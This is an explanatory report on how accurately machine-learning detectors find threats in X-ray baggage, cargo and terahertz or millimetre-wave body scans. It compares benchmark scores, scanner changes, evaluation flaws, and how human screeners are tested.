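On public test images, a good threat recogniser now reaches a mean average precision (mAP) of about 0.9 for the kinds of item it trained on, when the test scans resemble the training scans. The score drops, sometimes to a fraction of that, when the scanner or the items change. The score also doesn't measure how many harmless bags the model would flag.

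### How mean average precision works

The score combines precision, the share of the model's marks that are right, with recall, the share of the threats present that the model finds. Recall resembles the hit rate but counts objects instead of scans. A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision, so researchers plot one against the other for every threshold. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve:

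AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. Suppose some test scans contain four knives, and the model draws five boxes labelled "knife":

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

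Each knife the model finds adds 0.25 to recall, so the AP is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. The fourth knife adds nothing because the model never marked it. If the AP for scissors is 0.89, the mAP over the two classes is 0.79.

The usual version of the score, mAP50, counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union, is at least 0.5. A stricter version, mAP50:95, averages the score over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an overlap of 0.62 counts as correct at only three of them (0.50, 0.55 and 0.60), so the strict score depends heavily on how tightly the boxes fit. Scores below are mAP50 unless marked as strict.

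### The public datasets

Researchers test most models on a handful of public collections:

| Dataset | Scans | Item classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 1,059,231 | 6: guns, knives and hand tools | Subway stations |
| OPIXray | 8,885 | 5: scissors and kinds of knife | Staged by inspectors at an airport |
| HiXray | 45,364 | 8: laptops, phones, water and other everyday items | Real bags at an airport |
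| PIDray | 47,677 | 12: weapons, tools, lighters, power banks and others | Airport, subway and railway checkpoints |
| CLCXray | 9,565 | 12: blades and liquid containers | About half from subways, half staged |
| EDS | 14,219 | 10: mostly everyday items | Bags packed by researchers, three scanners |
| IEDXray | 17,360 | Several kinds of improvised explosive device | Staged bags |

Human security inspectors labeled each scan in *SIXray*, a dataset from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, by whether it contained a prohibited item. Another team later found prohibited items in 2,578 of the scans marked as harmless, which adds 29% to the original 8,929 scans with such items. A model that spotted one of these missed items would have been penalized for a false alarm. The ten-detector comparison below uses that team's corrected version, which has 11,401 scans with boxes around the items.

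OPIXray's test scans are divided into three groups by how much other objects cover the item. *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection*, the paper that introduced PIDray, says that earlier work had rarely dealt with items deliberately hidden among messy objects. PIDray's test set has about 9,500 scans with one prohibited item, 3,700 with several, and 5,000 in which the item is deliberately hidden. These last scans test how well a model copes with a person hiding something from view, but not how well it handles an object designed to mislead it, which is a separate line of research.

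The newest collection, from April 2026, covers improvised explosive devices, which the others leave out. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lack of a public, representative set of such scans had held back machine learning for detecting them. Their scans range from a device on its own to heavily cluttered bags.

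### Ten detectors on six datasets

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers split the same dataset in different ways, compute mAP differently, or test on private images. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani's team tried to remove these differences by training ten detectors on six of the datasets in the table (all except IEDXray) and scoring them by the same rules. The results below give mAP50 first and then the strict score for YOLOv8, a standard convolutional network; a hybrid that combines a backbone with attention and the YOLOv8 head; and Co-DETR, a large pure transformer.

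| Test scans | YOLOv8 | Hybrid | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 0.901 / 0.794 | 0.906 / 0.793 | 0.893 / 0.735 |
| OPIXray | 0.868 / 0.413 | 0.906 / 0.429 | 0.928 / 0.423 |
| HiXray | 0.845 / 0.564 | 0.841 / 0.551 | 0.857 / 0.531 |
| CLCXray | 0.733 / 0.636 | 0.740 / 0.640 | 0.772 / 0.654 |
| PIDray, one item | 0.911 / 0.846 | 0.912 / 0.837 | 0.904 / 0.819 |
| PIDray, several items | 0.914 / 0.812 | 0.910 / 0.799 | 0.911 / 0.770 |
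| PIDray, hidden items | 0.797 / 0.682 | 0.803 / 0.685 | 0.741 / 0.607 |
| EDS, another scanner | 0.547 / 0.386 | 0.588 / 0.408 | 0.653 / 0.450 |

No design was best on every dataset. Averaged over the six datasets, Co-DETR had the highest mAP50 (0.826) and the hybrid had the highest strict score (0.604, just ahead of YOLOv8's 0.600). Accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the model, and neither the number of scans nor the number of classes explained the differences between datasets.

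Overlap alone lowered accuracy only slightly on OPIXray, where YOLOv8 scored 0.877 on items with little or nothing over them and 0.852 on items that other objects covered severely or completely. On PIDray, YOLOv8 scored 11 points lower on scans with hidden items than on scans with one item, and Co-DETR scored 16 points lower. The two groups of PIDray scans may differ in other ways too, so hiding may not explain the whole gap.

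The two versions of the score also differ widely on OPIXray, where every detector found most of the blades but drew boxes that fitted poorly. The blades' long, thin shape may be part of the reason. If a true box measures 100 by 10 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 3 pixels too low, an error an officer would hardly notice, the overlap is already down to 700/1,300, or 0.54.

The comparison contradicts several earlier papers, which reported that extra modules built for X-ray images, such as ones that bring out the edges of covered objects, improved detection. Cani's team added three such modules to YOLOv8, and each lowered the average score from 0.799 to about 0.735. The team suggests that the modules fit poorly into a modern detector because they were designed for older ones.

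The plain and modified networks used different optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights) on OPIXray and EDS, which could explain part of the gap between them. But on SIXray, CLCXray and PIDray they used the same optimiser, and the best modified network still trailed the plain one by between 1 and 6 points. The conclusion therefore probably holds, at least for YOLOv8. Switching to a newer version, YOLOv12, also made almost no difference.

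YOLOv8's overall PIDray score is 0.897 in the main table but 0.874 in another. It should be compared with Co-DETR's 0.852 using the lower score, because both are plain averages of the three groups of test scans. YOLOv8 then leads by about 2 points, about half its lead in the main table.

On one desktop graphics card, YOLOv8 took 7.5 milliseconds per image, the hybrid 12 and Co-DETR 187. The team describes the transformers as slow, but a bag spends about three seconds passing through a scanner, so the delay matters mainly where one computer has to serve many lanes.

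The best SIXray result of 2026 comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose network relates the low-energy image to the high-energy one. It reached an mAP50 of 0.939 and a strict score of 0.802, taking 1.7 milliseconds per image. Its mAP50 is 3 points above the best in the earlier comparison, and its strict score is less than 1 point above the best. Both differences are approximate because Hossain and colleagues divided the scans differently, testing on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. When the model only had to find threats, without naming them, it found 93.9%.

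### A prototype for US checkpoints

None of these tests used an airport's own equipment, but an earlier TSA-funded project came closer. Researchers from Duke University and the manufacturer Rapiscan built a threat recogniser into the 620DV, a scanner used at American checkpoints that takes two views of each bag, nearly at right angles. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes how they packed bags with clothes, electronics and other ordinary contents, hid threats in them and produced 13,786 labelled images, which took more than 400 hours. The threats were firearms, sharp objects, blunt weapons, and containers of liquids, aerosols or gels.

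They trained four networks on 70% of the images and tested them on 20%, keeping the rest to tune the settings:

| Network | mAP | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage detector (SSD) | 0.752 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN, 101-layer backbone | 0.917 | 0.222 |
| Faster R-CNN, 152-layer backbone | 0.924 | 0.254 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception ResNet backbone | 0.941 | 0.812 |

Liang and colleagues recommended the third network as the best compromise between speed and accuracy. The one-stage detector was faster than a checkpoint needs but lost too much accuracy. One-stage detectors have improved since then, as the YOLOv8 results show.

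Using both views raised the scores a good deal. Liang and colleagues rescored the third network, without changing it, on the assumption that an officer sees both views. They counted a threat marked in either view as found in both, but still counted the false marks from each view. The score for the weakest of the four categories rose from 0.786 to 0.935, and the average for all four rose from 0.92 to 0.98.

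The prototype ran alongside the scanner's existing software for detecting explosives and drew its boxes on the same screen. It needed only a faster processor and a graphics card. The published tests used scans from a laboratory machine that was set up differently from TSA's. TSA also tested the prototypes itself. Liang and colleagues call those results promising but give no figures.

### Staged bags and repeated scans

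The test images in the Duke project were closer to the training images than images from real traffic would be. To save time, the team scanned the same bag many times, turning it over, changing the threat inside and swapping a few of the harmless objects. They kept the two views of each scan together when they divided the images, but scans of nearly the same bag could still end up in both the training and test sets.

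The same threat objects also appeared repeatedly. The 3,366 images of blunt weapons show only ten different objects, an average of 337 images each. With a nearly random split into training and test images, the network would have trained on all ten objects before the test. A high score then means that it recognises those particular objects in new positions, but doesn't show how well it would recognise a hammer of another make.

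Staging also changes how often threats occur. TSA officers found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags in all of 2018, while the Duke dataset alone has 3,480 images with a firearm. OPIXray has no harmless scans, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate per bag. Many detection programs also drop images without bounding boxes from training by default, and a model that has never trained on harmless scans tends to make mistakes on them.

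Precision and mAP both depend on the share of test scans that contain a threat. If a model flags 90% of scans with a threat and 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its flags are right when half the scans contain a threat. In the full SIXray collection, where the original labels put the share at 0.84%, the same model with the same hit and false-alarm rates would flag about 8,000 scans with a threat and 52,500 without, so only 13% of its flags would be right. SIXray also has three smaller subsets for studying how this imbalance affects training.

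*Balanced X-ray Security Dataset and Enhanced YOLO for Contraband Detection* instead describes a dataset with 12 kinds of item in more equal numbers. Its 13,728 images were made by combining scans from SIXray and PIDray, adding altered copies of some and discarding others. This gives a network more examples of rare items to train on, but makes the data less like what passes through a checkpoint.

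*Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (2020) explains a problem with training on a mix of staged threats and real traffic. If every threat appears in a staged scan and the real scans are all harmless, a network can do well in training just by recognising which scans are real. The method by Sigman and colleagues, described in the previous section, addresses this by making the two kinds of background hard to tell apart. It improved precision and recall for most kinds of threat on the staged scans. The researchers say it could also reduce false alarms on real traffic, the result an airport would care about most, but they left those figures out.

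### A different scanner

Domain shift is a difference between training and working conditions that lowers a model's accuracy. Scanners differ by make, as described earlier, and EDS shows that wear also matters. It contains scans of bags with the same ten classes of object from three machines, whose images differ in colour, depth and texture partly because the machines had aged differently. A model might therefore lose accuracy even on the scanner it was trained on as that scanner ages.

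Researchers using EDS train a model on scans from one machine and test it on scans from another, which gives six combinations. YOLOv8 scored between 0.454 and 0.619. Co-DETR did best in every combination, with an average of 0.653. Attention gave mixed results on the same scans in the smaller test described in the previous section, so the advantage seems specific to this transformer and its training. None of these results shows exactly how much the change of machine reduced accuracy, because nobody in the comparison tested a model on the scanner it had trained on.

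Other studies did measure a drop on scans from other machines, and its size varies widely. Akcay and Breckon report that one model in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) scored 88% on its own dataset and 85% on SIXray scans from other machines. They also cite Caldwell and colleagues, who found transfer between scanners difficult, partly because the machines' settings were unknown.

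Hossain and colleagues tested their SIXray model on other datasets without retraining. Its score fell by 5.4 points on OPIXray and by 12.2 points on HiXray. The HiXray result is hard to interpret because SIXray and HiXray have no classes in common. SIXray's classes are weapons and tools, while HiXray's are things like laptops and water bottles, so a model trained only on SIXray can't label any of HiXray's classes.

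Adding other types of image to the training data can reduce the loss of accuracy between machines. Bhowmik and colleagues trained a network on scans from one machine and tested how well it found laptops in scans from another. Its average precision was 0.763 when it was trained on ordinary coloured images alone, and 0.835 when the training set also included the low-energy, high-energy and material images. The extra images had hardly helped on scans from the original machine, so they may be useful mainly for preparing a model for unfamiliar equipment.

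Another remedy uses unlabelled scans from the new machine, which an airport can collect by running it. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) starts with a detector trained on labelled scans from the old machine and makes two copies of it, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts what is in a lightly altered scan from the new machine, and the student learns to give the same answer for a heavily altered version of that scan. The student also keeps training on the labelled scans so that it does not drift away from the correct answers.

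On EDS, an older detector trained on scans from one machine and tested on scans from another had an average mAP of 40%. Adaptation raised this to 56%, slightly better than the best earlier method, at 55%. A more modern transformer backbone with the same adaptation averaged about 73%. Heidari and colleagues did not test that backbone without adaptation, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The score for umbrellas fell from 85% to 77% after adaptation, which is a reason to retest an adapted model on every class.

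### Items the model never trained on

New kinds of item are harder to detect than familiar items on a new scanner. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) describes a detector that compares each object in a scan with item names, so an operator could add a new item by typing its name. After training on SIXray, the detector was given the item lists of two other datasets without further training. It scored 0.141 on one and 0.152 on the other, PIDray, while an earlier method scored 0.117 and 0.145. Detectors trained on PIDray score between 0.68 and 0.80 even on its hidden items. The change of scanner will also have lowered the open-vocabulary detector's scores, and some of the items were not new to it because the lists partly overlap with SIXray's.

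Anomaly detectors don't need a list of items to look for, but they are less accurate on listed items. One system, which compares each scan with a rebuilt version as GANomaly does and can use a classifier to name what it finds, reached an mAP of 0.794 on the public dataset SIXray and 0.748 on another, OPIXray, without retraining for either. YOLOv8, trained on each dataset separately, reached 0.901 and 0.868, and the best scores are now 0.939 and 0.928. Recognisers therefore score 11 to 18 points higher on the items they were trained to find. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different test scans, and it doesn't measure how well the anomaly detector finds items missing from the lists.

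The difference in false alarms can be larger. Griffin's *Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*, a presentation from University College London, describes an anomaly detector that learned from ordinary parcels. It caught 90% of firearms and raised a false alarm on 18% of parcels. A recogniser trained to find guns in cargo containers caught 95%, with a false alarm on one container in 120. The sensitivity d′ was about 2.2 for the anomaly detector and 4.0 for the recogniser. The images differed, though, and the anomaly detector might also have caught things the recogniser wasn't trained to find.

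### Cargo and the 98% figure

Anomaly detection suits cargo better than baggage, because shipping documents list what a container should hold and the contents are often uniform. A much-quoted result comes from a 2025 study by Bipin Gaikwad, Eric Miller and colleagues at Tufts University, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The university's news service, Tufts Now, reported that their model "is accurate 98% of the time".

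The team inserted artificial three-dimensional objects into images of normal cargo, such as tyres or wine bottles. A network learned to separate the altered images from the normal ones, so nobody had to label anything by hand. The first objects had simple shapes such as cylinders, and later ones were more complicated, including animal tusks and jugs. Gaikwad said in Orange's interview *Contraband AI efficiently detects anomalies in shipping containers* that the model could also detect and locate kinds of object that had not appeared in its training.

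The 98% is the model's accuracy at telling normal cargo images from images with an inserted object, not the share of real smuggled goods it would catch. According to Tufts Now, the whole study used simulated data. The study's acknowledgements credit a colleague for computer models of the truck, the container, the cargo and the anomalies. However, Orange, a French telecommunications company, describes the test data as both real and synthetic.

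Neither account gives separate detection and false-alarm rates, which matter at the scale of a border. If half the test images contained an anomaly, 98% accuracy could mean that the model caught every anomaly but flagged 4% of normal cargo, or that it missed 4% of anomalies and raised no false alarms. About 25 million containers enter the United States each year by sea, road and rail. With one image per container, a 4% false-alarm rate would produce about a million alarms a year, and a 2% rate about half a million.

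A more recent cargo study, *Enhancing GANomaly-Based Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Cargo Inspection* (Alotaibi and Nasrabadi, 2026), had less success with an older design, GANomaly. It tried five versions of the model's training penalties and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. This can't be compared directly with 98% accuracy, because the measure and the images were different, but it is far from near-perfect separation. Miller said the Tufts model would need much more work, including tests on many kinds of real material, before anyone could use it in a port, where it would pass possible anomalies to a person for review.

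## How accurate are they on terahertz and millimetre-wave scans?

Learned models score lower on terahertz and millimetre-wave images of people than on X-ray images of bags, and there is much less evidence about them. On the main public dataset, the best detector in the original study reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.60, compared with about 0.9 for good X-ray models. Laboratory systems that identify chemicals or find defects inside objects have reached 89% to 99%, but with few samples and in controlled conditions.

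### Objects hidden under clothing

A passive scanner records the weak thermal radiation that bodies and objects emit or reflect. The contrast may be only a few kelvin, so the detector must be very sensitive. An active scanner works as radar and gets a far stronger signal. Bandyopadhyay, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Electronic Terahertz Imaging for Industrial Applications*, note that security applications currently seem to favour active scanners, probably because their images are sharper.

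*Active Terahertz Imaging Dataset for Concealed Object Detection* (Liang, Xue and Li, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of active terahertz images. Its 3,157 images show ten volunteers from the front and back, with up to three objects under their clothes. Well over half the images show no object. The paper's introduction gives 1,347 concealed objects, but its class counts add up to 1,349. The 11 classes include phones, wallets, knives and a class for unknown objects.

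The scanner works at 140 GHz, which is in the millimetre-wave range as defined earlier, although many researchers start the terahertz range at 100 GHz. It resolves details as small as 5 mm. The average object covers about 1% of the image.

The team trained four existing detectors on 2,555 images and tested them on the other 602:

| Detector | mAP | Images with at least one object found | Images with a false mark |
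|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.393 | not reported | not reported |
| YOLOv4 | 0.414 | 84.5% | 0.6% |
| FRCN-OHEM | 0.423 | 83.9% | 19.0% |
| RetinaNet | 0.480 to 0.603 | 91.5% | 1.3% |

Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, raised RetinaNet's score from 0.546 to 0.590, and a finer feature map for small objects raised it by about another 0.01. A deeper backbone lowered the score to 0.536, probably because the dataset is too small to train a larger network.

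These scores are uncertain because the test images contain only 147 objects by Liang, Xue and Li's count, or about 13 per class, so one extra hit or miss can shift a class's score by several points. Every detector scored zero on one class, which had only 64 examples in the whole dataset and looked much like another class. Without that class, RetinaNet's best mAP would be 0.66.

RetinaNet found something in 91.5% of images despite its modest mAP because an image counts as a detection if the model marks just one of the hidden objects, whereas missed objects and wrong names also lower mAP. An officer who is going to search the passenger anyway may not need the right name.

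The 1.3% is harder to interpret because, according to the paper's formulas, both percentages are shares of the same set of images. If so, at least 91.5% of those images must have contained an object, and the 1.3% is weak evidence of how often the model would flag a person carrying nothing. The paper also doesn't mention using different volunteers for training and testing, so the detectors had probably trained on images of the same ten people they were tested on.

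Passive datasets are about as small. One has 3,309 images of only 125 by 195 pixels, 2,846 of which show objects of 12 kinds, according to *DEF-YOLO* (2025), a study of weapon detection in thermal images. *Concealed Object Detection for Passive Millimeter-Wave Security Imaging* (2022) describes a 94 GHz scanner that the researchers built to get better images for a transformer-based detector. It distinguishes points 0.36 degrees apart, or about 2 cm at three metres. The researchers consider its images at least as good as those of commercial passive scanners. But each image takes about five minutes, so the results may not carry over to a scanner that has to keep a queue moving.

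Other researchers have tried to make active scanning cheaper by taking fewer measurements. *Towards Large-scale Single-shot Millimeter-wave Imaging for Low-cost Security Inspection* (2023) trained a network to find five common kinds of hidden object in fully sampled images, then tested it on images that an algorithm had reconstructed from 10% of the usual measurements. The network still found the objects, but it failed on images reconstructed by other methods. A scanner that needs fewer measurements can use fewer antennas, which are a large part of its cost.

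### From an image to an alarm

Airport body scanners reconstruct an image from reflected waves, and software called automated target recognition searches it for anything unusual under the clothes. If the evidence at some point on the body passes a threshold, the software marks the corresponding place on a generic figure, the same for every passenger. The officer sees this figure instead of a picture of the passenger and searches the marked area.

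A model that seems very accurate on each part of the body can still cause many needless searches, because every part it checks adds another chance of a false alarm. US researchers have divided the body into 17 zones. If each zone had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 16% of passengers carrying nothing would set off an alarm. To keep that share to 5%, the rate per zone would have to be about 0.3%.

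TSA looked outside the industry for better software partly because the scanner manufacturers' algorithms were expensive, hard to update and prone to false alarms, according to FedScoop's *TSA wants your best passenger screening algorithms*. In 2017 TSA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened the Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with $1.5 million in prizes. Entrants had six months to train models on scans of 1,000 volunteers, and the organisers then tested the models on scans the entrants had not seen.

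The scans came from a new millimetre-wave scanner with higher resolution than the ones in airports. The volunteers varied in build and wore anything from light summer clothes to heavy winter ones. For each zone of each body, a model had to give the probability p that the zone held a threat. Kaggle scored the answers by logarithmic loss:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the zone holds a threat and 0 if it does not, and a lower average is better. A model that gives a real threat a probability of 90% scores 0.11 on that zone, and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30, so the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. The average is hard to translate into a hit rate. If one zone in ten held a threat, a model that always answered 10% would score 0.33 without using the scans.

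DHS announced the eight winners in July 2018. Jeremy Walthers won the first prize of $500,000 with a set of deep networks that processed views from several angles, and Sergei Fotin came second by combining two-dimensional and three-dimensional data, according to the official announcement in Airport Improvement. In their slides, *Prize Competitions for R&D*, Fortune and Lewis count 11,510 entrants and report that the algorithms exceeded the organisers' already optimistic hopes. Outlining the object proved as difficult as detecting it. Fortune and Lewis add that a probability for every zone makes it easy to draw the full ROC curve, from which an airport could choose its own threshold. Neither the announcement nor the slides include such a curve or a hit rate.

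*Detecting Zones and Threat on 3D Body for Security in Airports* (Guimaraes and Tofighi, 2018) reports 98.3% accuracy on the same scans, but the figure is misleading. The researchers cut the scans of 200 people into 287,660 thin slices and trained AlexNet to sort them into 34 classes, one for each body zone with a threat and one for each zone without. They seem to have shuffled all the slices before dividing them into training and test sets. Because each person contributed about 1,400 slices, the network would then have trained on slices almost identical to the test ones. It also got credit for recognising the part of the body, which is much easier than finding a threat, and only a minority of slices contained a threat.

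The competition did influence later equipment. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Collaboration and crowdsourcing propel HD-AIT airport screening technology to commercialization*, a DHS laboratory tested prototypes of the new scanner, and Liberty Defense licensed the design in March 2021. The licence requires the company's machines to work with government-owned detection algorithms, so the government could replace the software without replacing the scanner.

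### Walk-through scanners at Frankfurt

Most body scanners require passengers to stop and hold a pose. Frankfurt Airport has become the first to use walk-through scanners regularly, in Concourse A of Terminal 1. Passengers walk at normal speed through the QPS Walk2000, made by the German company Rohde & Schwarz. Millimetre waves penetrate their clothing, and software that the airport describes as AI-based marks possible threats on an avatar in real time. Staff then check only the marked area, according to *Frankfurt is the World’s First Airport to Regularly Use Walk-Through Scanners*, an announcement by Fraport, the company that runs the airport.

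*Fraport sets "new standard of passenger security"* (Future Travel Experience, February 2025) reports that the German Federal Police, who approve new inspection equipment, authorised full use of the scanners after a trial of about a year. About 18,000 departing passengers use the checkpoint each day, and Fraport planned to extend the scanners to other lanes and to the new Terminal 3. The manufacturer's 2026 website also describes their use to screen employees at Dallas Fort Worth.

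Moving passengers are harder to scan because the body shifts while the machine is measuring. At the start of the trial, Rohde & Schwarz (2023) described it as a direct comparison with the stationary scanners already in the concourse, meant to make walk-through checks just as reliable. That is the right test, but neither company's announcement gives the results. The approval implies that the scanner met the police's requirements, but it doesn't show how often the scanner misses something or stops a passenger who is carrying nothing. If all 18,000 passengers used it, each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate would mean about 180 more searches a day.

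### Identifying chemicals

An image shows that an object is present but usually not what it is made of. Terahertz spectroscopy is meant to identify the material from the frequencies it absorbs. In the time-domain version, a laser triggers bursts of terahertz waves, each lasting less than a trillionth of a second, and a detector records the electric field of the echo over time. A Fourier transform converts this record into a spectrum. Any covering adds its own echoes, which can distort the spectrum and make the same chemical look different in different packages.

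Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and imaging of chemicals and hidden explosives using terahertz time-domain spectroscopy*, classify individual pulses within the echo instead of the spectrum of the whole echo. Their system, built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), cuts the record into pulses, each 13 trillionths of a second long. These come from the top of the sample, the metal plate beneath it and the bottom of the sample, with later ones from waves that bounced around inside it. A convolutional network classifies each pulse separately without using its arrival time, which changes with the thickness and packaging of the sample. The shape of the pulse that has passed through the material changes much less. Each point on the sample gets the label of the most confident prediction. A second network, a transformer, processes all the pulses together to find the edges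 of the sample, and a vote among neighbouring points then removes isolated errors.

The researchers tested four pharmaceutical ingredients and four explosives, including TNT, in samples 10 mm across and 2 to 4 mm thick. The system labelled 99.42% of points correctly on new uncovered samples. It also worked on cracked tablets, although it had trained only on intact ones. When the researchers hid the explosives under a paper cover 0.18 mm thick, without retraining the networks, average accuracy fell to 88.83%, ranging from 76% to 99% for the individual explosives.

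That average includes the background, where there was no chemical. If it is a plain average of the five classes, the model mislabelled about 13% of background points under the paper. This is the study's closest figure to a false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in mail screening because almost every envelope is harmless. The model can only label a point as one of the materials it was trained on. The study did not test everyday substances such as sugar or soap, so it does not show whether the model would mistake one of them for an explosive. Jiang and colleagues leave mixtures of chemicals to future work.

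The set-up is also far too slow for a checkpoint. The beam is about 2 mm wide, and a motor moves the sample under it in 1 mm steps, stopping for a three-second measurement at each point. An area of 12 by 12 mm took 447 seconds. At that rate, a sheet of A4 paper would take about 54 hours. The delay comes from the scanning, as the analysis takes only about one second. The researchers propose replacing the single detector with an array that measures many points at once. In the meantime, they suggest using the set-up for tasks such as checking tablets, swabs or suspicious powder in the mail.

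### Finding defects inside objects

Industry already uses terahertz waves to inspect car paint and pipe coatings, according to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. Most such systems scan point by point. *Rapid Sensing of Hidden Objects and Defects* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a UCLA device that detects defects without scanning the sample or forming an image. It has four 3D-printed plastic layers, two in front of the sample and two behind it. Each layer is a 100-by-100 grid of small squares whose different thicknesses delay the waves by different amounts. The researchers used deep learning to choose the thicknesses before printing. Once printed, the device needs no computer to process an image, because the layers redirect the waves so that a defect changes the signal at a single detector.

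The detector measures the intensity at two wavelengths, 0.8 mm and 1.1 mm. The score is

s = I₁ / (I₁ + I₂)

where I₁ is the intensity at 0.8 mm and I₂ the intensity at 1.1 mm. A score of 0.5 or more indicates a defect. With intensities of 6 and 4, for example, the score is 0.6 and the sample fails.

In simulation, the device detected 89.62% of 2,000 defects inside a stack of two silicon wafers. The false-alarm rate was 0%, but this was based on a single simulated defect-free sample, which scored 0.4988. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4989 would have raised the detection rate to 90.48%, but the researchers kept 0.5 because the slightest measurement error could cause a false alarm at the lower threshold. The device detected all the simulated defects 3 mm wide and 0.3 mm deep, but only 57% of those 0.75 mm wide at the same depth.

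Li and colleagues then tested it on real silicon, where it correctly flagged nine defective samples, some with defect shapes and angles absent from its training, and passed one defect-free sample. To estimate false alarms, they measured another defect-free sample ten times and averaged the measurements in every possible group of five. About 10.7% of the 252 averages indicated a defect. The groups overlap and all come from one sample, so this figure reflects how much the measurements vary and is a poor guide to how many good parts a factory would reject. Packaged chips are harder to inspect and are covered in the section on tampered electronics.

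### What limits the accuracy

Scans made at a wavelength of 1 mm have blurring and interference patterns that ordinary photographs do not. Raising the frequency is the most direct way to sharpen the images, but higher frequencies penetrate fabric less well and weaken faster in air, so scanner designers have to trade detail against range. Terahertz waves also cannot pass through metal and hardly penetrate water or living tissue. Radio regulations further limit the choice of frequency by banning all transmissions in some bands between 200 and 232 GHz, according to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. They also list weak contrast and long scanning times among the problems that keep terahertz imaging out of wider use.

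Better models can compensate for some noise, but they need training examples, which are scarce. In their 2023 review, Smith and Torlak found no established benchmark for short-range radar images of this kind, so researchers mostly generated their own data, often by simulation. The DHS scans have not filled the gap. The competition rules barred entrants from sharing them publicly, according to Daks, who competed, in *tsa kaggle*. Scans of people also raise more privacy concerns than scans of suitcases, and ten volunteers cannot represent the variety of bodies and clothing at an airport.

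One way to manage with less data is to explain the task to a general model instead of training a new network. In *Smart Eyes for Silent Threats* (2025), researchers gave vision-language models a written explanation of how terahertz images form and a series of images of the same scene at different frequencies. The models had to decide whether a plastic explosive was visible in each image, then identify the clearest image and the explosive's position in it. However, as described earlier, general models located items poorly even in X-ray scans.

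No public study appears to have compared a learned model with trained operators on the same terahertz or millimetre-wave scans. This may be partly because airport officers see only a mark on a generic figure, so they do not learn to read the images, and airports have no operator hit rate to compare with the software's. The Frankfurt trial compared one machine with another, and official audits of US body scanners, covered in a later section, serve a different purpose. Researchers have been able to compare models with operators on X-ray images, where people still look at every scan.

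## Do models detect more than human operators?

The published figures do not show whether models detect more threats than human operators. Companies that sell detection software for baggage scanners report hit rates from 80% to 98%. Airport screeners catch about 80% to 90% of threats in routine monitoring, and fewer when the type of item was not in their training. But the two sets of figures come from different bags, threats and false-alarm rates. A direct test would have screeners and a model judge the same scans, and none of the studies below did that.

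### How airports and laboratories test screeners

A screener who misses a real weapon usually never finds out, so airports have to create test cases with known answers. Threat image projection (TIP) does this during normal work by adding a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The TIP hit rate is the share of inserted threats for which the screener pressed the button. Under European Union rules, screeners whose rate falls below a set minimum must take extra training.

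In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. The average hit rate stayed below 90% until the end of 2017 and rose further after that. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or familiar with the images. Each of the airport's two scanner types drew on a library of about 1,000 images, which showed every item from four angles, and the airport replaced as little as a tenth of the images each year.

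One screener's TIP score is partly luck, because some inserted threats are much easier than others. The study therefore estimated reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Reliability rises with the number of images according to a standard formula:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ the reliability with k times as many images. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.8, the usual minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, took 159 images, or 1.7 times as many. By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 and 0.8 took 189 and 324 images, because most screeners now scored near the top and differed less from one another. More than 80% of the screeners saw fewer than 324 images in those six months,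 so their scores alone were not reliable enough for the airport to decide which of them needed retraining.

To check whether TIP scores reflect the ability to find real threats, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better. A score one standard deviation above average raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half, which would lift a screener from the average hit rate of 79% to about 85%. That average was lower than the hit rate in TIP, so TIP can rank screeners but overstates how many real threats they would find.

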